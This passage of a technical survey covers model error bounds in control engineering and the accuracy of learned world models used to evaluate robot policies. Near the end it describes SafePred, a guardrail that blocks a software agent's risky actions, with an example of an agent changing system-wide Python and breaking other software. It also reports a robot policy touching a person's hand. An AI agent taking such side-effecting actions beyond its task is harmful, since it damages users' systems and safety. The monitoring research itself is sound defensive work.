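For the original plant, the condition is conservative by a factor of four. The model's error is largest at a frequency of about 9, where a loop with a gain of 50 amplifies signals by only about 9. The amplification reaches 50 only at much higher frequencies, where the error is almost zero. If the engineer multiplies the error by the amplification at each frequency and checks that every product is below 1, they can certify gains up to 204, which is practically the exact limit. But this requires knowing how the error varies with frequency.

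### Closeness under feedback

Two plants can also respond very differently to the same input and yet behave almost identically under feedback. JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?* compares three plants from a textbook by Åström and Murray: 100/(s + 1), 100/((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²) and 100/(s − 1). Under a constant input, the outputs of the first two look alike, while that of the third grows without limit. With the controller u = r − y, the first and third both settle within about 1 percent of the target, while the second, which has extra lags, is unstable. The gap metric measures how close two plants are under feedback by comparing the sets of all input and output pairs they allow, instead of their outputs for the same input. A closely related measure, the ν-gap, runs from 0 to 1. It is 0.02 between the first and third plants, but 0.89 between the first and second. Every controller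 that stabilises a model has a margin on the same scale, and it also stabilises any plant whose ν-gap from the model is smaller than that margin.

### Spillover in flexible structures

Spacecraft engineers encountered the problem in the 1970s, when they planned structures so large and light that they would bend. Such a structure vibrates in infinitely many patterns, called modes, each with its own frequency. A controller's model can include only a few modes. Balas showed in *Feedback control of flexible systems* (1978) that the omitted modes can make the control loop unstable, and illustrated this with a beam with one actuator and one sensor.

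This can happen on a beam supported at both ends, with the actuator a quarter of the way along, the sensor three quarters of the way along, and a controller that pushes against the velocity the sensor measures. In the slowest mode, the whole beam moves up and down together, so the push slows the motion. In the next mode, the two halves move in opposite directions. When the beam moves up at the sensor, it moves down at the actuator, and the controller pushes it down further. If this adds more energy than the beam's natural damping removes, the vibration grows, which a model with only the slowest mode would not predict.

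The controller creates feedback around a mode missing from the model only if the sensor picks up that mode, which Balas calls observation spillover, and the actuator excites it, which is control spillover. Moving the sensor to the middle of the beam, which stays still in the second mode, would solve the problem for that mode but create it for the third. Among other remedies, Balas suggested filtering the sensor signal before it reaches the controller.

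Adding more modes to the model can make control worse. Balas (1981), in *SPS Flexible System Control Assessment Analysis*, studied a proposed orbiting station that would beam solar power to Earth as microwaves. A larger model would slow the onboard computer, so its commands would reach the actuators late. If they came late enough, they would amplify the disturbances they were meant to reduce.

### Controllers that adjust their own gains

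An adaptive controller changes its gains while it runs so that the plant's output follows the output of a chosen reference model. By 1980, researchers had proved that several such controllers were stable. But their proofs assumed that the engineer knows the difference in degree between the denominator and numerator of the plant's transfer function. A single fast lag that the engineer's plant model leaves out violates this assumption.

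In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985), Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues took an adaptive controller designed for the plant 2/(s + 1) and simulated it on a plant with an additional factor of 229/(s² + 30s + 229). With fixed gains, the loop around the simulated plant is stable only up to a feedback gain of 17, whereas the loop around the simpler plant is stable at any feedback gain.

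| Target | Disturbance in the measured output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | none | no instability observed |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | gain drifts, then unstable |
| 0 | constant 3 | gain drifts, then unstable |

At a frequency of 16.1, the plant's output is inverted relative to its input, as in the example with the gain of 204. The drift has another cause. The controller changes each gain at a rate proportional to the tracking error times a measured signal. A lasting disturbance appears in both, so their product has a nonzero average and the gain keeps moving in one direction, while the output can look settled for a long time. A smaller disturbance only delays the instability. Halving the amount that remains in the output quadruples the time the loop takes to fail.

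Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) had concluded in an earlier report with the same title that these algorithms were not a serious practical alternative to other methods. The 1985 paper was a little milder and accepted them where something else, such as a known backup controller, guarantees stability. In a commentary printed with it, Karl Johan Åström traced the failures partly to inputs that gave the controller too little information about the plant at the frequencies that mattered. He suggested adding small test signals or switching off the adaptation when the data are poor.

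### Planning with an error bound

In model predictive control, a program searches for the sequence of inputs that gives the best predicted result while keeping the predicted outputs within their limits. It applies the first part of this plan, measures the result and plans again. Each search must finish before the next input is due, so engineers often give the program a reduced model. The best plan often keeps an output right at its limit. Lorenzetti and Pavone (2019), in *Error Bounds for Reduced Order Model Predictive Control*, point out that such a controller can violate a limit even when the error from reducing the model is small. They compute a bound on this error beforehand and tighten the limits by that amount.

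A fixed margin has to cover the worst input the controller might choose. *Robust reduced-order model predictive control using peak-to-peak analysis of filtered signals* (Köhler, Scholz and Zeilinger, 2025) instead lets the margin depend on the plan. Its example is a chain of 50 masses connected by springs and dampers, which has 100 states. The controller pushes on the last mass and has to bring the first one to position 1 without going beyond it. The reduced model has eight states and is accurate for slow motions. When the controller planned with this model and ignored its error, the full chain moved quite differently from the prediction and overshot the limit.

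The repair adds one variable, δ, to the reduced model:

δ' = −λδ + γq²

Here q measures how strongly the planned motion excites the error, and λ and γ are constants computed beforehand from the full model. The output error never exceeds √(λγδ). Like the residual bound for contracting systems, δ grows while something drives the error and decays afterwards. The program must keep the predicted position plus this error bound below 1, and it also includes the bound in the objective it minimizes.

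If q is defined as the combined size of the input and the reduced state, holding the chain still at position 1 counts as a large excitation, even though the reduced model is very accurate there. Köhler and colleagues therefore filter these signals to keep only fast changes. For the same plan, the resulting bound was about four orders of magnitude smaller than those from two earlier methods, one with a fixed margin and one that also depended on the input. Both earlier bounds were far larger than the range in which the mass was allowed to move, so they would have ruled out every plan.

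With the new bound, the full chain approached position 1 and stayed below it. The same reduced model also predicted the chain's motion much better than before. Error was now penalized, so the program chose smooth inputs, for which eight states are enough.

The guarantee holds only if the plant is linear and stable and the engineer knows its equations and starting state exactly. It covers a single plan over a fixed period (300 seconds in the example), and Köhler and colleagues only outline how to extend it to repeated planning. They also chose the filter by hand. *Full-Order Safety for Nonlinear Reduced-Order MPC* (2026) similarly tightens the limits by predicted errors, but for nonlinear models. The controller in Asadi and Sharma's *Safety-Aware Dimension Selection for Reduced-Order Model Predictive Control* (2026) instead varies the model, using the fewest states with which it can still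 find a plan that is certain to be safe.

### Safe commands for a robot that follows them late

Robots often come with a tracking controller that turns a commanded velocity into motor forces. An engineer can then plan as if the robot were a point that moves at exactly the commanded velocity. If the engineer limits the point's speed towards a wall to αh, where h is the distance to the wall and α is any positive constant, the point never reaches the wall, because the limit shrinks in proportion to the distance.

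A real robot needs time to change speed. Suppose its acceleration, in metres per second squared, is four times the difference between the commanded and the actual speed, and it starts at rest one metre from the wall. If the engineer commands the highest permitted speed with α = 1, the robot stops short of the wall. With α = 2, it is still moving when it reaches the wall, and would overshoot by 4 centimetres if the wall weren't there. As with the proportional gain, a value can fail in the full model even though any value works in the reduced one.

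Cohen, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety-Critical Controller Synthesis with Reduced-Order Models*, give a general condition for choosing α. They use a simulation function V of the full state, which plays a similar role to the function V in an approximate bisimulation. V must be at least ρ times the square of the difference between the actual and the commanded velocity, and it must decay at a relative rate of at least λ. The reduced model's controller has to keep an additional safety margin, whose size depends on a constant ε. The quantity

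B = h − V/μ

then stays positive if it starts positive, provided that λ ≥ α + εμ/(4ρ). Since V is never negative, h stays positive too, and the robot never touches the obstacle. Put simply, the tracking error has to die out faster than the robot may approach. The constant μ sets how large the tracking error may be at the start, so the guarantee doesn't cover a robot that is already racing towards the wall. If the tracking error never dies out completely, or the reduced model is not exact, the theorem guarantees only that h stays above a certain negative number.

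In simulations, a drone flew safely around a cylindrical obstacle with α = 0.5 and α = 1, but came too close with α = 2. Cohen and colleagues also tested a hopping robot, which is much harder to model. A person steered it with a joystick without regard to obstacles, and a program adjusted the commands using the two-dimensional point model. With α = 0.4, the robot avoided every obstacle. When the tracking controller is a black box and V is unknown, Cohen and colleagues suggest starting with very small values of α and ε and raising them until the robot performs well enough. Without V, nobody can check the theorem's condition, so the evidence for safety comes from the trials. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies the same kind of transfer to humanoid robots.

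### How optimisation finds a model's errors

A program that searches for the best plan will tend to find plans that the model overrates. Suppose 100 plans are equally good, and a model misjudges each one's value by a random amount with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model will overrate the plan it ranks highest by about 2.5 on average. Accuracy on typical inputs is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on the inputs an optimiser picks. This also applies to AI agents that plan inside a learned world model.

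A valid error bound helps most when it is part of what the program optimises. Let m(p) be the predicted value of a plan p, t(p) its true value and b(p) a bound on the difference. If the program chooses the plan p with the largest m(p) − b(p), and p* is the plan that is truly best, then

t(p) ≥ m(p) − b(p) ≥ m(p*) − b(p*) ≥ t(p*) − 2b(p*).

The chosen plan is thus worse than the best plan, p*, by at most twice the error bound b(p*). The model can be badly wrong about all other plans without affecting this guarantee, as long as b is large enough to cover the errors. If the program maximises m(p) alone, the loss can be as large as b(p*) + b(p), and b(p) may be enormous for the plan it picks.

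## Checking the full model against the real plant

The error bounds so far compare one model with another. Bounding the gap between the full model and the real machine requires measurements. Waszak and Andrisani (1999) point out in *Uncertainty Modeling via Frequency Domain Model Validation* that most work on robust control, the design of controllers that tolerate model errors, assumes the engineer already has a correct bound on this gap.

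### Refuting a model

In *Model Validation* (1992), Smith and Doyle show how to test such a bound. The engineer specifies a model and limits on two kinds of error. Disturbances act on the plant regardless of the input, while unmodelled dynamics, such as the fast lags in the last section, respond to it. The test checks whether the model, combined with some disturbance and some unmodelled dynamics within these limits, could reproduce the measurements exactly. If it couldn't, the data invalidate the model. If it could, a later experiment may still invalidate the model, which is why Smith and Doyle call "model validation" a misleading term. The test needs no assumptions about the plant, which may well be nonlinear.

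Take a one-state model of a house that advances in steps of one hour:

x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + u(k) + w(k)

Here x is how far the indoor temperature is above the outdoor temperature, u is the heating and w is a disturbance of at most 0.2 degrees. The house starts at the outdoor temperature, the heating stays at 1, and the thermometer is exact. Each prediction starts from the previous measurement.

| Hour | Predicted | Measured | Difference |
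|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1.55 | 1.70 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 1.85 | 2.10 | 0.25 |

The third difference exceeds 0.2, so these data refute the model. The engineer can rescue it by raising the limit on the disturbance to 0.25, or by allowing for unmodelled dynamics, which add a term v(k) that depends on the heating up to that hour. Smith and Dullerud, in *Nonlinear Functional Characterizations of Uncertainty in Model Validation*, give the condition for this, which comes from *A time-domain approach to model validation* by Poolla, Khargonekar and colleagues (1994). Some linear dynamics with a gain of at most γ can turn u into v exactly when, at every hour, the size of v so far is at most γ times the size of u so far. (Size is the square root of the sum of squares.)

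If there is no disturbance, v must equal the differences in the table. The smallest sufficient gain is then 0.100 after one hour, 0.127 after two and 0.178 after three. This condition allows the unmodelled dynamics to change over time. If they must stay the same, the smallest gain is 0.184.

The three measurements therefore fit a disturbance of 0.25 with no unmodelled dynamics, unmodelled dynamics with a gain of 0.178 and no disturbance, and many mixtures of the two. Which explanation is right matters once a controller sets the heating to u = −kx. A disturbance of limited size cannot make this loop unstable, so if there are no unmodelled dynamics, any positive k below 1.5 keeps it stable. But a gain of 0.178 could mean that the heater is 17.8 percent stronger than the model assumes, which would make the loop unstable from k = 1.27. Smith and Doyle note that engineers run many experiments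 to separate the two effects.

Smith and Dullerud show how the engineer can also require the disturbance to look like white noise, meaning its values are nearly unrelated from one moment to the next. One way to measure this is to multiply each value by the next one (and the last by the first), add up the products and divide by the sum of the squared values. For the differences in the table this gives 0.82. With a limit of 0.5, disturbance alone could not explain the differences, though three values are far too few for a serious test.

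Poolla and colleagues reduce the test to convex optimisation problems, some of them linear programs, which computers solve efficiently. According to Smith and Dullerud, the test can become NP-hard when there are several separate sources of unmodelled dynamics. Their program therefore searches for a proof that no explanation exists, and if it finds none, the question may stay open. Smith and Doyle's method treats each frequency separately and can accept an explanation in which the unmodelled dynamics respond to future inputs. It can therefore fail to reject a bad model, but its refutations are valid.

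The same test can monitor a plant while it runs. If the errors needed to explain the data grow slowly, the plant may be wearing out, and a sudden jump suggests a failure. For example, if the heating is off in the fourth hour and the thermometer shows 1.40 instead of the predicted 1.05, the smallest gain jumps from 0.178 to 0.27. *Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) extends the idea to plants that switch between modes. A program searches for a sequence of modes that would explain the recording, and if none exists, the recording refutes the model of normal operation.

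### A smaller model that fits better

Engineers can also compare a reduced model with measurements directly. In *Grey-Box Experimental Identification of Reduced-Order Models for Grid-Forming Converters*, Cardenas, Kenzelmann and colleagues (2026) did this for a grid-forming converter, which connects a source such as a battery to the power grid and helps hold the grid's voltage and frequency steady. They changed the power setting of a laboratory converter in steps, from full power to 90, 80 and 50 percent and back, and recorded its output. They then fitted up to 13 parameters of a full model with 19 states, and did the same for three reduced versions.

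In the table, a fit of 100 percent means exact agreement, and 0 percent means the model predicts no better than a constant equal to the average measured value. The damping ratio describes how quickly the main slow oscillation dies out, and at a ratio of zero the oscillation continues indefinitely.

| Model | States | Fit | Damping ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, with design values | 19 | 46% | 0.048 |
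| Full, fitted | 19 | 58% | 0.123 |
| Singular perturbation, states chosen by frequency | 13 | 68% | 0.086 |
| Singular perturbation, states chosen by energy | 13 | 71% | 0.120 |
| Balanced truncation | 10 | 75% | 0.022 |

Balanced truncation fits the recording best, but its stability differs most from that of the fitted full model. The oscillation halves every 0.7 seconds in the full model and every 4.1 seconds in the balanced truncation. Cardenas and colleagues prefer the energy-based version as a compromise because it keeps the full model's damping.

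It is unclear which damping ratio is right. Cardenas and colleagues did not measure damping separately, and the full model is a doubtful reference because it fits the recording worse than all three of its reductions. They also used the same recording to fit the models and to score them, so the percentages may not hold for new data. They varied only one input, the power setting, and kept several parameters at their design values in every fit.

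### Building the reduced model from data

*Model Order Reduction from Data with Certification* shows how to build the small model from two recordings of a linear plant when there is no full model to reduce. Both recordings start from the same state, one with a varying input and one with no input. Each must contain noise-free values of every state variable and its rate of change, at more moments than there are state variables. It must also be possible to stabilise the plant with feedback, and the plant's state matrix A must be invertible unless the engineer already knows the input matrix B.

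Without an input, the rates of change are A times the state, so the second recording determines A. The first recording then determines B, so under these assumptions the data determine the plant completely.

The method next looks for a simulation function, as in the robot example of the last section, but of the form

V = (x − Θx̂)ᵀP(x − Θx̂)

Here x̂ is the state of the reduced model and Θ translates it into the plant's state variables. An optimisation program finds a matrix P and a feedback rule for which

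V ≥ α|y − ŷ|² and V' ≤ −κV + ρ|û|²,

where û is the reduced model's input and α, κ and ρ are constants. If V starts at zero, it never exceeds ρ/κ times the square of the largest input, so the output error is at most √(ρ/(ακ)) times the largest input.

Unlike in balanced truncation, the plant and the reduced model receive different inputs. The feedback rule adds a correction proportional to x − Θx̂ to the plant's input. The guarantee therefore covers only a plant that runs with this correction, and the controller has to measure every state variable all the time.

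All five benchmarks are simulations. In the tasks called "reach and avoid", the system has to reach a target without hitting obstacles.

| System | States | Reduced states | Task | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | 5 | 1 | stay in a safe region | 6 |
| Spacecraft | 4 | 2 | reach and avoid | 10 |
| Blood glucose | 7 | 1 | stay in a safe region | 250 |
| Cart with double pendulum | 6 | 1 | tracking | 7 |
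| Large test system | 25 | 2 | reach and avoid | 48 |

Each calculation took less than a second, and all the plotted runs (30 for the motor, 50 for the spacecraft and 20 for the large system) met their requirements. But the error bounds do not prove that every run would meet them. The printed formula for the bound lacks the square root, which makes the bound too small for the motor and the spacecraft. For the motor, the printed bound is 0.73 and the corrected one is 2.7. Neither is small enough to fit as a safety margin inside the motor's safe region, which is at most 0.5 wide in each of the three restricted variables.

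For the spacecraft, the bound rises from 0.36 to about 1.5, but the target is a square with sides of length 1. For the large system, even the printed bound of 0.86 is too big, because the target is 1 wide in one direction and the margin must fit on both sides. The evidence for these three systems therefore comes from the simulated runs.

*From Noisy Data to Hierarchical Control* by Samari, Sandberg and colleagues (2026) includes the square root and relaxes the requirements on the data. Its method works in discrete time and needs one recording, which can include disturbances if the engineer knows a limit on their size. The error bound has an extra term for the disturbance, so it stays above zero even without an input. For nonlinear plants, the same group's *Data-Driven Model Order Reduction of Nonlinear Systems with Noisy Data* (2025) requires a list of functions that contains every nonlinear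 term in the plant's equations, with an extension for incomplete lists. One of its two test cases is a simulated circuit with 20 states.

### Certifying every plant that fits the data

With noisy data, many plants can explain the same measurements. In the house example, if we replace the 0.5 in the model with an unknown number a and allow a disturbance of at most 0.25, the first measurement doesn't constrain a because the house started at zero. The second limits a to between 0.41 and 0.86, and the third narrows this to between 0.50 and 0.79. Under constant heating of 1, the temperature settles at 1/(1 − a), which is anywhere from 2.0 to 4.9 degrees. Any single model the engineer picks will therefore get the final temperature wrong by at least 1.4 degrees for some house that fits the data.

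Burohman, Besselink and colleagues (2021) apply this idea to balanced truncation in *From data to reduced-order models via generalized balanced truncation*. They describe the set of all linear plants consistent with the data and an assumed noise bound. They then look for one pair of matrices P and Q that satisfies the Lyapunov inequalities for every plant in the set. If such a pair exists, it defines the directions to keep.

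The usual bound, twice the sum of the discarded values, limits the error between each plant and its own reduction. The engineer doesn't know which plant is the real one, so the chosen reduced model may be the reduction of a different plant. Burohman and colleagues therefore compute two bounds that hold for all plants in the set. One is known in advance and covers every possible reduced model, and the other applies to the chosen model.

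The method fails if the set contains an unstable plant. In the house example, this happens once the assumed disturbance limit reaches 0.6, because a = 1 is then consistent with the data. With a = 1, constant heating would make the temperature rise forever.

Other data-driven versions of balanced truncation start from the plant's measured response to sine waves. The Gramians are integrals over all frequencies, and a weighted sum over the measured frequencies can approximate them. *Data-driven balanced truncation for second-order systems with generalized proportional damping* (Reiter and Werner, 2025) does this for mechanical structures and keeps the mass-damping-spring form in the reduced model. It assumes that the damping matrix is a combination of the mass and stiffness matrices, with weights that may depend on frequency. It bounds the errors in the reduced model's matrices by the error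 of replacing the integral with a sum, which is separate from measurement noise. *Data-driven Implementations of Various Generalizations of Balanced Truncation* (2025) covers further variants that also need only such frequency measurements.

### Noise bounds and random samples

Burohman and colleagues' guarantee covers inputs that nobody has tried, but only if the plant is linear and the noise bound is correct. The engineer may not be able to tell from the data that the bound is wrong. Suppose the real value of a is 0.85 and a cold draught lowered the third temperature by 0.345 degrees, more than the assumed 0.25. The engineer would still calculate that a lies between 0.50 and 0.79 and conclude that the temperature settles below 4.9 degrees, when it settles at 6.7.

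Many kinds of noise have no strict limit. If the noise is normally distributed and the engineer sets the bound at three standard deviations, each reading has a 0.27 percent chance of exceeding it. Over 250 readings, the chance that at least one does is 49 percent. A larger bound makes this less likely, but it admits more plants and so weakens the certificate.

Guarantees from random sampling depend on other assumptions. If an engineer draws 299 test situations at random and the plant passes every test, the failure rate is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. This guarantee holds for nonlinear plants and needs no noise bound. But it allows some failures, and it applies only to situations drawn in the same way as the tests, so testing the house only in January gives no guarantee for July.

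*Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) assumes that the unknown plant belongs to the class of Lipschitz continuous systems, which limits how quickly its behaviour can change from one state to a nearby one. The method builds an abstraction of the plant from old recordings and checks whether a new recording fits it.

### Where a flight simulator can be trusted

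Aviation regulators require a written record of where a model has been compared with reality. To have a simulator approved by the US Federal Aviation Administration for training airline pilots, the operator must submit a test guide that compares it with data from the real aircraft, manoeuvre by manoeuvre, with a tolerance for each. In the phugoid, a slow oscillation in which the aircraft trades height for speed, the period must agree within 10 percent. In addition, either the damping ratio must agree within 0.02 or the time the oscillation takes to halve or double in amplitude must agree within 10 percent. These rules test the damping directly, since a model can fit the data well overall and still get the damping wrong.

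For training in recovery from stalls and other upsets, the rules also divide the simulated flight conditions into three regions. Confidence is high in the first, where engineers have matched the model to flight tests, and moderate in the second, where the model rests on wind tunnel tests or other reliable predictions. The third is extrapolation, which the rules treat as a best guess. During a manoeuvre, the instructor must be able to see how far to trust the simulator, for example on a plot of the angles at which the air meets the aircraft.

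An engineer can combine such a record with a safety proof. Suppose the model's error stays within a known bound throughout the validated region, and the reachable set, enlarged by that bound, lies well inside the region. The real plant then cannot leave the region, because it would first have to leave the enlarged set while still in the region, where the error bound rules that out. If the enlarged set extends beyond the region, the proof relies on the model in states where nobody has compared it with the plant.

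## How world models are used to check AI agents, and how accurate they are

Unlike airlines' flight simulators, learned world models rarely come with a written record of where they match the real system, and their users usually have no full-order model to compare them with. Trust in a world model therefore depends on how well its predictions match real runs. Since 2025, researchers have published many such comparisons, mostly for robots that handle objects on a table.

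### A test in six steps

Most tests roughly follow the procedure that Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, describe for a benchmark of eight robot tasks:

1. Take a real observation, such as the first camera images of a table with a cup on it, and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate".
2. Give both to the policy, which chooses the next movements.
3. Give these movements to the world model, which generates the images that the cameras should record next.
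4. Return the generated images to the policy, and repeat until the task ends or the time runs out.
5. Judge from the generated video whether the robot succeeded.
6. Run the same policy on the real robot from the same starting scenes, at least for a sample of them, and compare the scores.

After the first step, the policy receives only predicted images. A small error in one image can change the next movement, which changes the next image, so errors can grow as they do in a control loop. An episode in the study by Ma and colleagues takes 20 to 30 rounds of prediction. They collected 324,000 predicted segments, chained them into full episodes and had people score whether each episode's outcome matched the real run and whether the video was physically believable. A believable video with the wrong outcome is the most misleading case, because nothing in it looks wrong. Ma and colleagues found that,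 for an evaluator, following the robot's commands faithfully over a long run matters more than producing realistic images.

The fifth step also adds errors. Some studies use human judges, and others use a language model or an image classifier. In one benchmark, two AI models watched the same videos and disagreed about success or failure in about one case in ten, so a human expert had to decide.

### Google DeepMind's video simulator

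Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, tested eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot. Their world model was Veo 2, which normally generates video from text. They trained it further on robot recordings to predict the views from four cameras for a given sequence of robot poses. The five tasks included putting grapes into a compartment of a box. They used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and some of the instructions had typing errors or were in another language. Each predicted run lasted eight seconds, and people marked it as a success or a failure. The whole study included more than 1,600 trials on real robots.

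The simulator ranked the eight policies accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated with the real ones but were consistently too low.

The researchers then tried scenes unlike those in the training data, using an image editor to change the first camera image and later rebuilding the edited scenes with real objects. For the best policy, the simulator predicted that extra toys on the table would do the least harm, a coloured cloth under the objects more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up the most. The real trials confirmed this, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates across the kinds of change. The videos also suggested why unfamiliar objects caused failures, since the policy often reached for a familiar banana when told to pick up an unfamiliar brush. Comparing different policies on unfamiliar objects worked less well, because they all failed so often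 that their success rates differed little.

Choromanski and colleagues also used the simulator to look for dangerous behaviour. They generated scenes with a hazard that is apparent only from the image and the instruction together. In one, the policy was told to grab a red block quickly, and the simulator predicted that the gripper would touch a person's hand beside it. In another, it predicted that the robot would close a laptop with scissors still on it. When the researchers recreated these scenes with props, the real robot behaved the same way.

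An imperfect simulator is well suited to this use because searching many scenes in it endangers nobody, and a hazard that the real robot reproduces is real, however inaccurate the simulator is elsewhere. But the hardware trials started from hazards the simulator had already found, so they don't measure how many it missed. The simulator's known flaws include objects that appear from nowhere and poor predictions of contact with small objects.

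### Ranking and absolute accuracy

A developer can pick the best of several policies from a correct ranking alone, but needs accurate success rates to decide whether a policy is safe enough to use. Suppose a simulator's predicted success rates are always 60 percent of the real ones. Policies that really succeed in 50, 70 and 90 percent of runs then have predicted rates of 30, 42 and 54 percent. The ranking is correct and the predicted rates correlate perfectly with the real ones, but they are all too low. The developer could correct for this bias after testing a few policies on hardware, if the bias is the same for the next policy and the next kind of scene.

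Some newer world models also get the success rates nearly right. *PrimeSim* (Davies, Ma and colleagues, 2026) ran eight policies from the same 300 starting states in its world model and in LIBERO, a physics simulator. The policies succeeded in 29 to 85 percent of the LIBERO runs. The world model ranked all eight correctly, and its success rates differed from LIBERO's by 2.8 percentage points on average and 7.0 at most. An ordinary video model trained on the same kind of task was off by 8.3 points on average and underrated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points, a serious flaw if the developer is choosing among good policies.

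However, the reference here was another simulator, LIBERO. In the terms of the first section, Davies and colleagues measured the gap between a small model and a full-order model, but not the gap between the full-order model and a real robot. They note that all their tests in which a policy reacts to generated images were done in simulation.

Training a policy inside the world model raised its success rate in LIBERO from 61.7 to 73.2 percent, while the world model's own estimate rose from 60.1 to 71.9 percent. The estimate stayed slightly below the LIBERO rate, even though an optimiser tends to find a model's errors, which can inflate the estimate. However, the training was deliberately short.

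*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares its world model, HF-WM, with real robots. The comparison used six policies with 90 recorded sessions each, and GPT-5 judged the videos the model generated. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983 and differed by 2.4 percentage points on average.

But this test skipped the fourth step. The world model received the movements recorded in the real session, so the policy never reacted to a generated image. That makes the task easier, because errors can't feed back through the policy. The recorded movements may also reveal the outcome, since a robot that reaches for the cup a second time probably missed it the first time. And somebody had to run every policy on a real robot beforehand. The result is good evidence that HF-WM can reconstruct what happened from the movements, but weaker evidence that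 it could evaluate a policy nobody has run.

A high correlation also depends on which policies the researchers choose. Suppose that the real success rates have a standard deviation of s, and the evaluator adds independent errors with a standard deviation of e. The correlation is then about

s/√(s² + e²).

With errors of 3 points, the correlation is 0.99 if the policies differ widely (s = 20), but only 0.71 if they are close together (s = 3). The same evaluator can therefore look almost perfect on a mix of good and bad policies but help little in choosing between two good ones.

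The real success rates are also uncertain. With 90 sessions and a success rate near 50 percent, the standard error is about 5 points, so a world model that matched all 90 results would still leave the policy's long-run success rate uncertain by about 10 points either way.

### The right rate with the wrong failures

Two evaluators can produce the same success rate but differ on which runs fail or why. Here is an invented example with ten starting scenes.

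| Scene | Real robot | World model A | World model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | success | success | success |
| 7 | success | success | drops the cup |
| 8 | success | success | takes the wrong cup |
| 9 | drops the cup | drops the cup | success |
| 10 | hits a person's hand | takes the wrong cup | success |
| Success rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Model A identifies both failing scenes but attributes the dangerous one to a harmless cause. Model B is wrong about four of the ten scenes, yet the success rate it predicts is exactly right. An evaluator that ignored the videos and labeled 20 percent of the runs as failures at random would also get the rate about right, while misjudging 32 percent of the runs on average.

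In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors in seven world models. For their main results, they ran each of five policies 50 times on each of 20 tasks in RoboTwin, a physics simulator for two-armed robots. Experts labelled each failure as a planning failure, such as going for the wrong object, or an execution failure, such as dropping the right one. They also noted the stage of the task at which it happened.

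The world models' estimates of how often the two kinds of failure occur were off by 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points on average. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the RoboTwin runs, the frequencies changed by 6.1 points, so chance explains only a small part of the error.

The world model that best tracked success rates had a correlation of 0.597 with RoboTwin. Its correlation for the stages at which policies fail was almost zero, at 0.052. Repeating the RoboTwin runs gave correlations of 0.942 and 0.903, respectively, so a better evaluator could have done well on both. In one task, which required arranging blocks by size, a policy failed to grasp the small block in 66 percent of runs and failed at placing a block in 16 percent. One world model predicted 6 and 46 percent, which would have led a developer to fix the wrong skill.

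The benchmark also tests whether a world model can predict that a small change in the scene will make a policy fail. Zhang and colleagues picked 60 pairs of similar scenes whose success rates in RoboTwin differed by at least 30 points. In one pair, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees lowered the success rate from 100 percent to zero. Two of the seven models predicted a fall of 20 points, one predicted no change and four predicted a rise.

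Over all models and pairs, 95 percent of the predicted changes were too small. The researchers had selected pairs with large changes, which almost any imperfect evaluator would underestimate, so the direction of the predicted changes is more informative than their size. Even the best model for each kind of change got the direction right in only 59 to 76 percent of cases, compared with at least 95 percent for a repeat of the RoboTwin runs.

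One likely cause is that robot recordings mostly show successes. A model trained on them learns that an object rises when the gripper closes and lifts, and may then show it rising even when the gripper has missed it. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) altered recorded movements to create 160 test cases. Human annotators found faulty interactions in 48 percent of the videos from their world model. After further training with a reward for avoiding visible defects, the rate fell to 6 percent. The rates for four other models ranged from 7.5 to 54 percent. Tu and colleagues similarly found that six rival models all followed the commanded movements less accurately in failed runs than in successful ones.

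Google DeepMind's simulator predicted too few successes, which is consistent with world models tending to turn misses into successes, because a world model can make both kinds of error. It can make a successful run look like a failure by distorting an object, or make a failed run look like a success by letting the object float up with the gripper. These errors partly cancel in the success rate, so a small gap between the predicted and actual rates doesn't prove that either kind is rare.

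### Why a good correlation is weak evidence about rare harm

Six or eight policies are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. If we treat the six policies of Tu and colleagues as a random sample from a normally distributed population, the 95 percent confidence interval for their correlation of 0.983 runs from 0.85 to 0.998. Testing more policies would narrow the interval but would not solve the larger problem, which is that rare events hardly affect a success rate.

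Suppose a policy hits somebody's hand once in 1,000 runs. This lowers its success rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, far less than the mean gaps of 2.4 and 2.8 points in the best studies. A world model in which the accident never happened would therefore have almost the same gap and correlation. The real runs may not include the accident either, since the chance of not seeing it in 540 sessions is 58 percent.

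A more direct test is to collect real accidents and near misses, replay each from its starting scene in the world model, and count how many the model reproduces. If it reproduces 30 out of 30, and the collection is representative, its miss rate for accidents of that kind is below 10 percent with 95 percent confidence. This is still a statistical estimate rather than an error bound, but unlike a correlation of success rates, it measures the error that matters for safety.

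### Predicting what a software agent's action will do

For agents that operate computers, a world model can also check each action before it runs. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to get a Python project running and changes the system-wide version of Python. The project works, but other software that depends on the old version breaks. A guardrail that judges only the current step would probably allow the change.

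SafePred uses a language model as the world model. For each proposed action, the model receives a description of the screen, the task, the safety rules, the agent's plan and up to seven recent steps. It predicts the next screen and, in general terms, the later effects on the task, and lists the rules the action would break. If the resulting risk score is too high, SafePred blocks the action and returns an explanation to the agent, which revises its plan and proposes another action.

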